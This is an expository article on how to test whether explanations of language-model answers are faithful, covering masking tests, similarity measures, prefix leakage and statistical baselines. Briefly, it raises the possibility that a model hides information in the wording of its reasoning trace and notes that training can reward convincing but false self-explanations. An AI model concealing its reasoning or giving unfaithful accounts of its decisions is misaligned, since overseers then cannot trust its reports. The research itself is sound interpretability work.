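# Testing whether explanations of generated text and free-text answers are faithful

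## Faithful explanations and the masking tests built for classifiers

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. People use language models to summarise reports, answer questions and support decisions, and they often want an explanation of which parts of the document mattered or why the model gave its answer. An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually led the model to its output. The usual check is to hide the words that the explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes. Researchers designed this check for classifiers, which sort an input into one of a few categories, and it works reasonably well for them. It works much less well when the output is a paragraph, partly because of how a model writes one.

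### How a language model writes an answer

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software selects one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An answer of sixty tokens takes sixty runs, and each run depends on the tokens already generated.

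Greedy decoding always selects the most probable token, here "all", and tends to produce generic, repetitive text. Sampling instead draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about a third of runs would continue with "the". Temperature, a setting that the user or developer controls, changes how random the draw is. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. In the textbook's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, and a temperature of 10 gives each of the four words a probability of about a quarter.

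Sampling is the usual reason the same prompt (the text a user supplies) can yield different answers. In practice, answers still vary when the temperature is set to zero, even though this amounts to greedy decoding and should end the variation. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from an AI company, traces the remaining variation mainly to rounding. Computers round when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of the additions affects the total. That order depends on how many users' requests the server processes in one batch, which in turn depends on how many people are using the server. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny shift can swap their ranking, and the model then continues a different text.

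In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats of a prompt at temperature zero gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and about 9% for Meta's llama3.1-8b. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer. These rates surely differ for newer models. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that, at temperatures above zero, numerical noise hardly affects tokens whose probability is near 0 or 1 but significantly affects those between 0.2 and 0.8. Short answers also vary less because they contain fewer tokens, so a one-word verdict is much steadier than a paragraph. If an edited prompt produces a different paragraph, rerunning the unedited prompt might have done the same.

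### Faithful, plausible, and faithful to a source

Most later work takes its definition of faithfulness from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper on how to evaluate explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation seems to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge then acts on a false account of the model's reasoning.

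Faithfulness therefore cannot be measured by asking people whether explanations look right. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. The same objection applies to comparing explanations with ones that humans wrote for the same task, and to testing whether explanations help users perform better. For example, a tool could highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users who trust the more sensible-looking highlights would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

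When a language model writes the explanation itself, there are reasons to expect a wide gap between how convincing the explanation is and how faithful it is. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, point out that developers train models on human judgements of explanations, but the people judging can't see how the model works. Training therefore favours convincing text whether or not it is true of the model. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, cite studies in which people found a model's explanations persuasive even where its answer was wrong. It is less clear whether a model could report on itself accurately even in principle. Madsen and colleagues allow that it might, since the same network produces both the answer and the explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues are more doubtful, because the model predicts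 the explanation in the same way as the answer, with no extra information about how it produced that answer. These arguments can shift expectations, but finding out how faithful a given model's explanations are requires a test.

A test should also measure how faithful an explanation is. Any explanation is much simpler than the computation it describes, so it leaves things out, and a critic can always find some input where the omission matters. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore expected every method to fail a strict yes-or-no standard, and asked instead for measures that could show whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular task or range of inputs.

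Research on summarisation uses "faithful" differently, to describe a summary that its source document supports. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) divides failures into intrinsic hallucinations, which distort information in the source, and extrinsic ones, which add information that a reader could not infer from it. *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023) gives the example of a document that mentions an earthquake in 2020. A summary that dates the earthquake to 2015 contains an intrinsic hallucination, and a summary that adds a flood contains an extrinsic one. The 2020 paper found hallucinations in more than 70% of the single-sentence summaries produced by systems of the time. More than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were false, but a few were true even though the document did not contain them.

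That check compares an output with a document and does not examine how the model produced the output. A summary may match its source in every detail even though the model's account of how it wrote the summary is false. If a summary instead includes an invented flood, the model's explanation might still be correct that it drew on something other than the document.

### The forms an explanation can take

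*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) explains a single prediction in three ways. The model's task is to predict from a review whether a customer will buy a product. Given the review "The product was expensive but of high quality and very useful", it predicts a purchase.

A feature attribution scores each part of the input for its influence on the output. Here it would highlight "expensive", "high quality" and "very useful". Researchers can compute these scores themselves, for instance by measuring how much the output changes when they slightly change each part of the input, or they can ask the model to list the words that mattered. A counterfactual edit describes a change to the input and the output that would result. For example, the model would have predicted no purchase if the review had called the product expensive and not very useful. The third form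 is a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which the model writes before it answers. Here the model writes that the two favourable phrases outweigh "expensive", and then predicts a purchase.

A model can also write prose about its answer after giving it, which is the most familiar kind of free-text explanation. All of these count as self-explanations when the model produces them about its own output. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) denotes an explanation after the fact by $y \oplus \varepsilon$ and a reasoning trace by $\varepsilon \oplus y$, where $y$ is the answer, $\varepsilon$ is the explanation and $\oplus$ joins two stretches of text. The order matters because each token depends only on the tokens before it, so an explanation can influence the answer only if it comes first, and even then it may not.

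Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, chose to study prose explanations because they can express more than highlights. A highlight can only point at parts of the input, while a sentence can also mention background knowledge that the model used but that isn't in the prompt. This also makes prose explanations harder to test, because a tester can't delete background knowledge the way they can delete words from the prompt.

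### Naming the factors and depending on the text

Researchers have used "faithfulness" for two properties of prose explanations, which Siegel and colleagues named separately. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects the factors behind the model's decision. Causal faithfulness also requires the answer to depend on the reasoning that the model wrote. Only a reasoning trace can meet this requirement, because the text has to come before the answer.

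To study an explanation's content, researchers change the input. Under the working definition in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the new explanation should mention a single change to the prompt exactly when that change altered the model's decision. To study whether the answer depends on the reasoning, researchers change the reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) treats a step as irrelevant if replacing it with its logical negation leaves the answer unchanged.

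A trace can pass one of these tests and fail the other. A capable model may be able to solve the problem without writing anything down, in which case its trace might describe the relevant factors well even though deleting it would not change the answer. In the opposite case, the answer depends heavily on the trace, but the words no longer carry their usual meaning, so a reader learns little from them. This could happen because usage drifted during training or because the model learned to hide information in the wording. Siegel and colleagues raise both possibilities as reasons to measure the two properties separately.

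Researchers disagree about how much an explanation may leave out. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* requires completeness, meaning that the reasoning discloses every critical cause of the conclusion. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that prose compresses a much larger computation, so leaving out one influence may make an explanation incomplete without making it unfaithful. That seems right about prose, but it gives no rule for which omissions are harmless. If an applicant's race influenced a loan refusal, an explanation that left it out might also count as merely incomplete, even though an auditor would want to find that omission.

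### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Highlighted words are easier to test because anyone can check their importance by deleting them. Madsen and colleagues reason that if a piece of information is truly important, removing it should change the prediction significantly. The standard version of this test comes from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the snippets of text that support each label. ERASER calls these snippets rationales and scores a model's own rationales with two formulas, both of which assume the model is a classifier.

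A language model can play the part of a classifier. Jurafsky and Martin do it by giving the model the words "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and comparing the probability of "positive" as the next token with that of "negative". However the classifier works, write $m(x)_j$ for the probability that it assigns to its predicted label $j$ on input $x$. Let $r$ be the words that the explanation highlights, and $x \setminus r$ the input without them. Then

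$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Take a film review: "The plot drags, but the acting is superb and I loved every minute." A classifier labels it positive, and the explanation highlights "superb" and "loved every minute". Suppose the classifier returns these probabilities:

| Input | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| The full review | 0.95 |
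| The review without the highlighted words | 0.30 |
| The highlighted words alone | 0.90 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65, so the classifier's confidence in the label depended mostly on the highlighted words. Sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, so those words alone nearly reproduce the original prediction. Sufficiency is easy to misread because it measures a gap, so a lower score is better. Either score can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness means that the classifier became more confident without the supposedly decisive words, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation.

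The two scores detect different faults. If the explanation had highlighted only "superb", that word might still have been enough for a confident "positive", giving a good sufficiency score. But deleting it would have left "loved every minute" in place, so a low comprehensiveness score would have exposed the omission. An explanation can also do well on both scores by highlighting nearly everything. When a method gives every word a score, ERASER limits this by keeping only the top $k$ words, where $k$ is the average length of the human rationales in that dataset. To avoid relying on a single cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues also delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the resulting drops in probability.

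Deleting any words at all may disturb a classifier, so a drop of 0.65 is hard to interpret without a baseline. The benchmark therefore also reports scores for randomly ranked words. On film reviews, using the averaged version, a random ranking had a comprehensiveness of 0.058 and a sufficiency gap of 0.330. LIME, which makes many small changes to the input and fits a simple model to the results, had 0.187 and 0.093. The same experiment shows that plausibility and faithfulness can differ. It also tested rankings by attention weights, which are numbers inside the network that set how much each word contributes to the next stage of processing. These rankings agreed better with the human rationales than LIME's did (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect), but their comprehensiveness was lower, at 0.129.

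Later work supported the use of comprehensiveness and sufficiency for classifiers. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Guanqing (2022) observed that different faithfulness measures ranked explanations differently. They tested how often each measure scored a relatively faithful explanation above a random one, a property they call diagnosticity. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency had higher diagnosticity than the other measures they compared, and needed fewer runs of the model.

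These tests rely on four conditions that are easy to overlook when the input is a film review. The classifier has a fixed set of labels, so "positive" is the same outcome before and after the deletion. Its confidence in that outcome is a single number, so the tester can subtract one score from another. The tester also treats the input as still valid after the deletion. "The plot drags, but the acting is and I" is not English, but the classifier still returns a probability, and the tester attributes the drop to missing evidence rather than broken grammar. Lastly, the explanation points to specific words, so the tester knows what to delete. Jacovi and Goldberg sorted the further underlying assumptions into three, one of which is that each part of the input contributes independently.

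### A bridge, a question and two explanations

Now replace the film review with a short news item:

> The city closed the Mill Street bridge on Monday. An inspection report from the previous week found cracked cables on the eastern span. "Drivers should expect heavier traffic in the centre," the mayor said.

A user gives a language model a passage and asks, "Why was the bridge closed?" The model answers, "The city closed the bridge because an inspection found cracked cables." One explanation of that answer highlights the words "cracked cables" in the passage. The model writes another when the user asks for its reasons, "I relied on the inspection report, not on the mayor."

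The answer is faithful in the summariser's sense because the passage supports it, but it is still unclear whether either explanation is faithful. The model may have taken the cause from the second sentence. It may also have used parametric knowledge, which it learned in training and doesn't need to find in the prompt. Cities often close bridges because of structural damage, so a model could guess that cause from the question alone.

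An obvious way to test the highlight is to delete "cracked cables", which leaves a report that "found on the eastern span". The model then generates a new answer, which might be that an inspection found a problem with the eastern span, that the bridge had structural damage, or that the passage gives no reason. There is no list of labels for deciding which of these still counts as the original answer, so the comparison needs a measure of how much two texts differ, whereas the film review needed only a subtraction. Even with the passage intact, a second run might have produced "Inspectors had found damage to the cables", which has different words from the original answer but much the same meaning.

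The second explanation is harder to test. It makes one claim about the inspection report and another about the mayor, and either could be false on its own. The mayor's remark might have affected the answer without leaving any trace in it, for example by making a long closure, and so a serious fault, seem more likely. A tester could delete the mayor's sentence, the inspector's sentence, or only the words "inspection report", leaving the mention of cracked cables in place. These deletions may well give different results, and the explanation does not specify which of them would test it.

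## What counts as a change when the output is a text

A tester who deletes "cracked cables" from the bridge passage needs a number for how much the answer changed. Sarpong and Commey's survey of feature attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), describes the model as a function that returns a single real number, such as a classifier's score for one label. A language model returns text, so the tester must first choose a quantity to represent the answer, and that choice can affect whether the same explanation is judged faithful.

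The tester can either keep the original answer fixed and compute how probable it is after the deletion, or let the model write a new answer and compare the two texts. The first approach requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. With either approach, the tester has to decide which aspect of the answer to track.

### Choosing what to explain

The narrowest change to test for is a change in the next token. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, removed one word at a time from a model's context and checked whether its most probable next token changed. In one of their examples, the model gives "complete" a probability of 14.4% and "significant" 12.1%. Removing the word "and" from earlier in the text lowers "complete" to 8.5%, so "significant" becomes the most probable token. This test explains why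 the model wrote a particular word at a particular point, but it can mislead anyone who wants to understand the whole answer, because a trivial edit can swap two nearly tied candidates without changing the content much. Jiang and colleagues also asked people to judge 150 words that had flipped a prediction even though the model had called them irrelevant. The annotators agreed that 87% were superfluous to the reasoning.

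*Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) lists 17 problems with explaining generated text, two of which apply here. The first is that many tokens are not worth explaining. A word such as "a" often has little connection in meaning to the words before it, and if nothing in particular influenced a token, almost any explanation of it will pass a faithfulness test. The second is that tokens don't always match words. In the paper's example, the software splits "Himalayas" into "Himal" and "ayas", and it is unclear how the two halves should share the word's importance. Later researchers have mostly avoided the second problem by deleting whole words or phrases, but deciding which tokens deserve an explanation still takes human judgement.

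A broader target is the probability of the whole original answer. The tester feeds the answer's tokens back to the model one at a time and records the probability of each, which is called teacher forcing. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses this method to keep sampling noise out of the comparison. The result indicates how strongly the deleted words supported the answer's exact wording, which may not be what the tester wants to know. If the model would now write "damaged cables" instead of "cracked cables", the original answer could become very improbable even though the new one means almost the same thing.

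A contrast asks why the model wrote one thing and not another. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, use the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which the model GPT-2 continues with "barking". An ordinary explanation often puts most weight on "from", because that word calls for a verb ending in "-ing". If the question is why the model chose "barking" and not "crying", "dog" matters more, and for "barking" and not "walking" it is "stop". Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the model's score for token $y$ on input $x$, let $y_t$ be the token it chose and $y_f$ the alternative, or foil. The contrastive score for deleting word $i$ is

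$$\left[q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_t \mid x_{\neg i})\right] - \left[q(y_f \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x_{\neg i})\right]$$

The first bracket is the ordinary deletion score, and the second subtracts the deletion's effect on the alternative. To test whether this helps people, Yin and Neubig asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. They were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 63.1% with ordinary deletion scores and 64.6% with contrastive ones. The gain in accuracy was small, but the students called the contrastive explanations useful more often (65% against 47%).

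The main weakness of a contrast is that it depends on the foil. In the bridge example, deleting "cables" might make "cracked" and "frayed" less likely by the same amount. The contrastive score would then be zero, even though "cables" made both words more likely. A paragraph also has no obvious foil. A tester could compare the probabilities of two complete answers, one giving cracked cables as the cause and the other a flood, but the comparison would leave out any third cause.

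The tester can also track a single claim. The method in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) can target any selection of generated tokens, so the tester could score only "an inspection found cracked cables". This suits an explanation of where one piece of content came from, such as "I relied on the inspection report". It works less well when the answer repeats the claim or spreads it over several sentences, because the tester has to decide which words express it. Splitting the answer into atomic claims, each stating one fact, makes that decision more systematic.

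The last candidate is the meaning of the whole answer. The tester has the model answer again and judges whether a reader would learn something different. This is probably closest to what most users care about, but an overall judgement can miss a small, crucial change. If "unsafe" becomes "safe" in a long summary of an inspection report and nothing else changes, most of the summary's meaning stays the same.

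### Measuring the difference between two answers

If the original answer $y$ has $n$ tokens, $x$ is the prompt and $x \setminus r$ is the prompt without the highlighted words, the usual score for a fixed answer is the average fall in log-probability:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x \setminus r, y_{<t})\right]$$

$y_{<t}$ is the answer's tokens before position $t$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and a fall of one nat divides a probability by about 2.7. For a one-token answer, this measure is the comprehensiveness test on a logarithmic scale.

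The other measures compare the original answer with a new one. BLEU, originally a score for machine translation, counts how many short word sequences in the new text also occur in the original:

$$\text{BLEU} = B \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} \log p_k\right)$$

The term $p_k$ is the share of $k$-word sequences in the new text that match the original, and $B$ is a penalty applied when the new text is too short. ROUGE-L, a related score, is based on the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order.

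Embedding similarity is an attempt to compare meanings. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, $e(y)$, called an embedding, and the tester measures the angle between the two lists:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{e(y) \cdot e(y')}{\lVert e(y) \rVert \, \lVert e(y') \rVert}$$

BERTScore applies the same idea to individual tokens and matches those with similar embeddings. Its raw scores are hard to interpret because they fall in a narrow range. *BERTScore* (2019) therefore rescales a raw score $R$ to $(R - b)/(1 - b)$, where $b$ is the average score of a million pairs of randomly matched sentences. If $b$ were 0.85, a raw score of 0.92 would become 0.47, which readers are much less likely to mistake for a sign that the texts are nearly identical.

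An entailment score uses a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. The score is the log-odds, $\log\left[P/(1-P)\right]$, where $P$ is the model's probability that the new answer follows from the original. A tester who checks only this direction will miss lost detail, because "The bridge had structural damage" follows from the original answer about cracked cables, but the original doesn't follow from it. Researchers have also used entailment to score the removal of whole sentences. Some tests with gentler masking compare next-token distributions using the Hellinger distance.

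These measures do not always agree about which parts of a prompt mattered. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) used several of them to rank parts of the input. The ranking from BERTScore and the ranking from a measure based on a second summarisation model had a correlation of 0.75 for news summaries and 0.83 for question answering. Rankings from log-probability clearly differed from the rest. The researchers recommend log-probability when it is available, because its rankings also did well when evaluated with other measures. However, in a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, significantly more thought that the BERTScore explanations described the model better, which is evidence that those explanations are plausible but not that they are faithful.

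### An early method that combined several measures

A tester who distrusts any single measure can report several, as *XPrompt* does (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2024; also known as *JoPA*, for "joint prompt attribution"). Its method is meant to fix a different fault in masking tests. In the prompt "Write a story about the doctor and his patient", deleting either "doctor" or "patient" changes little because the model can infer each from the other. A method that deletes one word at a time may therefore rate both as unimportant. XPrompt instead searches for a set of $k$ tokens whose joint removal most reduces the probability of the original answer. It starts with tokens that a gradient calculation marks as influential, then repeatedly swaps one token in the set for one outside it and keeps the swap if the probability falls further.

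Chang and colleagues removed three tokens from each prompt and compared the results by word overlap, embedding similarity and probability. The probability ratio is the probability of the original answer after masking divided by its probability before. KL divergence measures how much the model's output probabilities changed. The results are for Meta's LLaMA-2 on questions about mental health. Captum is a method that scores tokens one at a time.

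| Tokens removed | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Embedding similarity | Probability ratio | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.723 | 0.615 | 0.787 | 0.958 | 0.023 |
| Chosen by Captum | 0.640 | 0.494 | 0.663 | 0.760 | 0.189 |
| Chosen by XPrompt | 0.575 | 0.403 | 0.602 | 0.710 | 0.238 |

XPrompt's tokens caused the largest change on every measure. Its lead on the probability ratio is unsurprising because its search minimises the probability of the original answer. Word overlap and embedding similarity provide better evidence because the search did not use those measures.

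The row for random tokens is harder to interpret. Removing them left the original answer nearly as probable as before, yet the new answers scored only 0.615 on ROUGE-L against the old ones. Some of that difference may come from ordinary variation between runs, but the comparison has no row for rerunning the unmasked prompt, so we can't tell how much.

### When the same claims come in different words

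Word overlap can be badly misleading, as a small example shows. The original answer is "The city closed the bridge because an inspection found cracked cables." A second run of the unmasked prompt gives "After inspectors discovered cracks in the cables, city officials shut the crossing." When the tester masks part of the passage, the model writes "The city closed the bridge because an inspection found cracked paving." Word F1 in the table balances the share of the new answer's words that appear in the original against the share of the original's words that appear in the new answer.

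| New answer | Same claims as the original? | Word F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second run, nothing masked | Yes | 0.35 | 0 |
| After masking | No, it gives a different cause | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The second run shares four words with the original, two of which are "the", and no pair of adjacent words, so its BLEU score is zero. A tester who saw only these scores would conclude that masking had almost no effect and that leaving the input unchanged had a large effect. Embeddings and entailment should handle the paraphrase better, though an embedding may also place "cables" and "paving" close together.

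### Dilution in long answers

Averages over tokens can hide a change in the part of an answer that matters. Suppose an answer has 40 tokens and masking removes the evidence for three of them, such as a cause, a place and a date. Each of the three loses 4 nats, which divides its probability by about 55, and the other 37 lose nothing. The average fall is

$$\frac{3 \times 4 + 37 \times 0}{40} = 0.3$$

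A test would give the same score if every token had lost 0.3 nats, which might reflect only a slight shift in style. In a 400-token answer, the same three losses would average only 0.03 nats per token. Jiang and colleagues treat a change of at least 0.1 nats per token as substantial, so the masked words would count as influential in the short answer but not in the long one. Losses can also cancel out if masking makes other tokens more probable.

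The published probability ratios for XPrompt may have the same problem. For a whole answer, a ratio of 0.958 would mean that the log-probability fell by only 0.04 nats in total, which seems too little for so much rewording. So the figures are probably averages over tokens.

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) adds up the log-probabilities without dividing by length, so the three lost facts contribute 12 nats however long the answer is. But 400 tokens that each lose a trivial 0.03 nats also add up to 12, so a sum can make a long answer look sensitive to everything. It seems better to report the fall in log-probability for each token, or to average only over the tokens that carry the claim. The tester should pick those tokens before masking anything, because picking the ones that fell furthest after masking would guarantee a large effect.

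### Earlier words give away later ones

Scoring a fixed answer has another flaw, often called prefix leakage. The model scores each token given the original answer's earlier tokens, including any that came from words since removed from the prompt.

Suppose the tester masks "cracked cables" in the passage and scores the original answer. The probability of "cracked" might fall from 0.80 to 0.02, a loss of 3.7 nats. The probability of the next token, "cables", might fall only from 0.95 to 0.60, or 0.5 nats, because it is a reasonable guess after "the bridge because an inspection found cracked". If the answer goes on to say "The damaged cables made the crossing unsafe", the loss there could be close to zero, because the first sentence already mentions the cables. The later claims then seem not to depend on the passage, although the model might never have made them without it.

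Measurements inside models suggest that this effect is large. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) used gradients to divide the influence on each generated token among the tokens before it. Across a set of factual questions, the model's own earlier output received 29% of this influence on average and the question received 25%. Much of the rest went to formatting tokens with no content. Excluding the earlier output from the calculation changed the ranking of the prompt tokens considerably. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.63, and only about half of the top five tokens stayed the same. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) found that early generated tokens depend strongly on the prompt, while later ones depend increasingly on what the model has already written.

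The same shortcut causes trouble in training. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) explains that a model always given the correct earlier words can learn to copy the easy tokens that follow without learning to plan the answer.

The earlier words influenced the later ones, so ignoring them would be wrong. Attribution graphs trace that influence back to the prompt. If 0.7 of the score for "cables" comes from "cracked", and 0.8 of the score for "cracked" comes from the passage, then the passage contributes 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the score for "cables" by that route, plus any direct influence. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes a similar method, FlashTrace, which follows such routes for a limited number of steps.

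A simpler remedy is to let the model write a new answer from the masked prompt, without any words from the original answer to help it. But this brings back the sampling noise that teacher forcing removed.

### Comparing masking with a rerun

Amara and colleagues pointed out that explanation methods compute a fixed score for a given output, but a different random draw can change the output and therefore the whole explanation. They knew of no work on this problem.

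A masking test can account for random variation between answers with a resampling baseline, which measures how much answers differ when the unmasked prompt is run several times. Suppose answers to the unmasked bridge prompt have an average similarity of 0.82 to one another and 0.80 to answers from the masked prompt. Reruns alone differ by 0.18, so masking accounts for about 0.02 of the 0.20 difference between masked and unmasked answers. Without the baseline, the whole 0.20 would seem to come from masking.

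Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. The tester draws $k$ answers $y_i$ from the original prompt and $k$ answers $y'_j$ from the changed one, then computes two sets of similarities, using a similarity measure $s$:

$$P_0 = \{s(y_i, y_j) : i < j\}, \qquad P_1 = \{s(y_i, y'_j)\}$$

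The first set contains the ordinary variation, and the second compares answers across the two prompts. The effect size $T$ is a distance between the two sets. To find out whether it is larger than chance would produce, the tester shuffles all $2k$ answers into two new groups and recalculates the distance, repeating this $B$ times. If $c$ of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as $T$, then

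$$p = \frac{1 + c}{1 + B}$$

A small $p$ means that random grouping rarely produces a difference this large. Shuffling reuses the same answers, so it needs no further runs of the model.

Rauba and colleagues tried the test on a healthcare question by adding an instruction to play a role. For GPT-4, the effect size was 0.22 with "Act as a doctor", which was not statistically significant, and 0.32 with an instruction to act as a comedian, which was. Someone who expected an effect size of zero when an instruction made no difference might think 0.22 was meaningful.

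The test still depends on the similarity measure. The instruction to act as a nurse had no significant effect with the standard embeddings but a highly significant one with BLEU. With three other embedding models, all four medical roles had significant effects. In prompts of 800 tokens or more, none of the eight roles had a significant effect. A test on a long document could therefore miss a real effect, and a null result is weak evidence that the model ignored a sentence. A tester who masks many sentences must also correct for chance findings. With 20 sentences and an overall error rate of 5%, the simplest correction requires $p$ below 0.0025 for each sentence.

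### How large a change is large enough

With enough samples, almost any edit becomes statistically significant. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Meta's LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct whether the statistician RA Fisher was great, then asked again with a harmless rewording that included "R.A. Fisher". Over 168,700 runs of each version, the model answered "yes" 87.0% of the time to one and 94.8% of the time to the other. The difference was real, but users would not consider the added full stops a reason for the answer.

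They therefore compare a changed prompt with a whole set of harmless rewordings. Let $\hat{p}_j$ be the share of "yes" answers for rewording $j$, and $\hat{p}'$ the share for the prompt under test. The score is the distance to the nearest rewording:

$$T = \min_j \left|\hat{p}_j - \hat{p}'\right|$$

The change counts only if $T$ exceeds a threshold, which depends on how many false alarms the tester will accept. In a masking test, the tester would check whether deleting "cracked cables" changed the answers more than rephrasing the passage did. Each extra rewording raises the chance that a noisy estimate lands near $\hat{p}'$ and hides a real effect.

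Amara and colleagues listed the choice of such a threshold as an unsolved problem. Acharyya and colleagues offer a principled way to choose one for questions with two possible replies. For a paragraph, the tester would also have to choose a similarity measure, and Rauba and colleagues show that results can depend heavily on that choice. The number of runs also grows quickly. Generating 20 answers for each of 20 masked sentences takes 400 runs, not counting reruns of the original prompt or its rewordings.

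## Why a masked prompt gives misleading evidence

A resampling baseline can show that masking changed an answer, but it can't show why. To explain the change, masking tests rely on two assumptions. The first is that masking removes the information in the parts of the prompt that the explanation names as important and alters nothing else. The second is that the model handles the masked prompt in the same way as the original. Under these assumptions, the named parts mattered if the answer changes and did not matter if it stays the same.

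Masking is reasonable enough when a classifier is judging a film review. When a language model writes free text, masking can alter much more than the information available, and the model may produce its new answer in a different way. These changes can make a false explanation look good or a true one look bad.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg traced the ways that researchers evaluate faithfulness to three assumptions. The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently of the rest. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend on linearity, since deleting some words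 measures their importance only if the remaining words keep their roles. Jacovi and Goldberg wrote in a footnote that they did not necessarily endorse the linearity assumption.

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that all three assumptions fail for large language models. The model assumption fails, they say, because the same model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. This seems the easiest of their objections to handle, because a tester can compare whole sets of answers. A bigger problem for masking is that a model can reach the same answer by different routes. For example, it might read the cause of the bridge closure in the passage, then guess the same cause when that information is masked, so the answer stays the same even though the reasoning has changed.

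Herrewijnen and colleagues argue against the prediction assumption because models are sensitive to trivial features of a prompt. Removing a comma can change the output, and adding "Please answer this question" can make a model less accurate. A tester who deletes a phrase also changes the prompt's punctuation and length, and any of these changes might affect the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues want testers to measure this sensitivity separately, which they could do by trying a set of harmless rewordings.

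They reject linearity because a model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. They suggest that if masking the words named in the explanation leaves the answer unchanged, this may itself be evidence that the explanation was unfaithful. But an unchanged answer shows only that the model could do without those words. It may still have used them when they were present, just as someone who reads the time from a wall clock has used the clock, even if they would have checked their watch had the clock been missing.

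### Inputs unlike the training data

Masking words in a prompt produces an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the model's training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) argues that people expect the resulting score to reflect what the model learned from data, but that a model's behaviour on such inputs depends heavily on accidents such as the random numbers that training started from. The common complaint is that nobody can tell whether a drop in confidence came from the missing information or from the oddity of the input. Hase, Xie and Bansal consider this complaint too weak, because for one trained model there is no ambiguity when the tester replaces some words and the prediction changes.

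They illustrate this with a classifier trained on single words. To test an explanation, the tester replaces the word with a mask marker that never appeared in training, so every masked input is identical. Suppose the classifier gives "superb" a 0.9 probability of being positive and gives the marker 0.7. The score for "superb" is the difference, 0.2. After retraining from a different random start, the classifier might still give "superb" 0.9 but give the marker 0.4. The score would rise to 0.5, although the classifier had learned nothing new about "superb".

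The method of removing words also affects accuracy. Hase and colleagues compared five methods on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models that researchers often train further as classifiers. They removed the same randomly chosen words each time, so differences in accuracy came from the method. Accuracy fell least when they blocked the model's attention to the words or replaced them with a mask marker. Filling the gaps with likely words and averaging the predictions was regularly more than 10 points less accurate than the best method.

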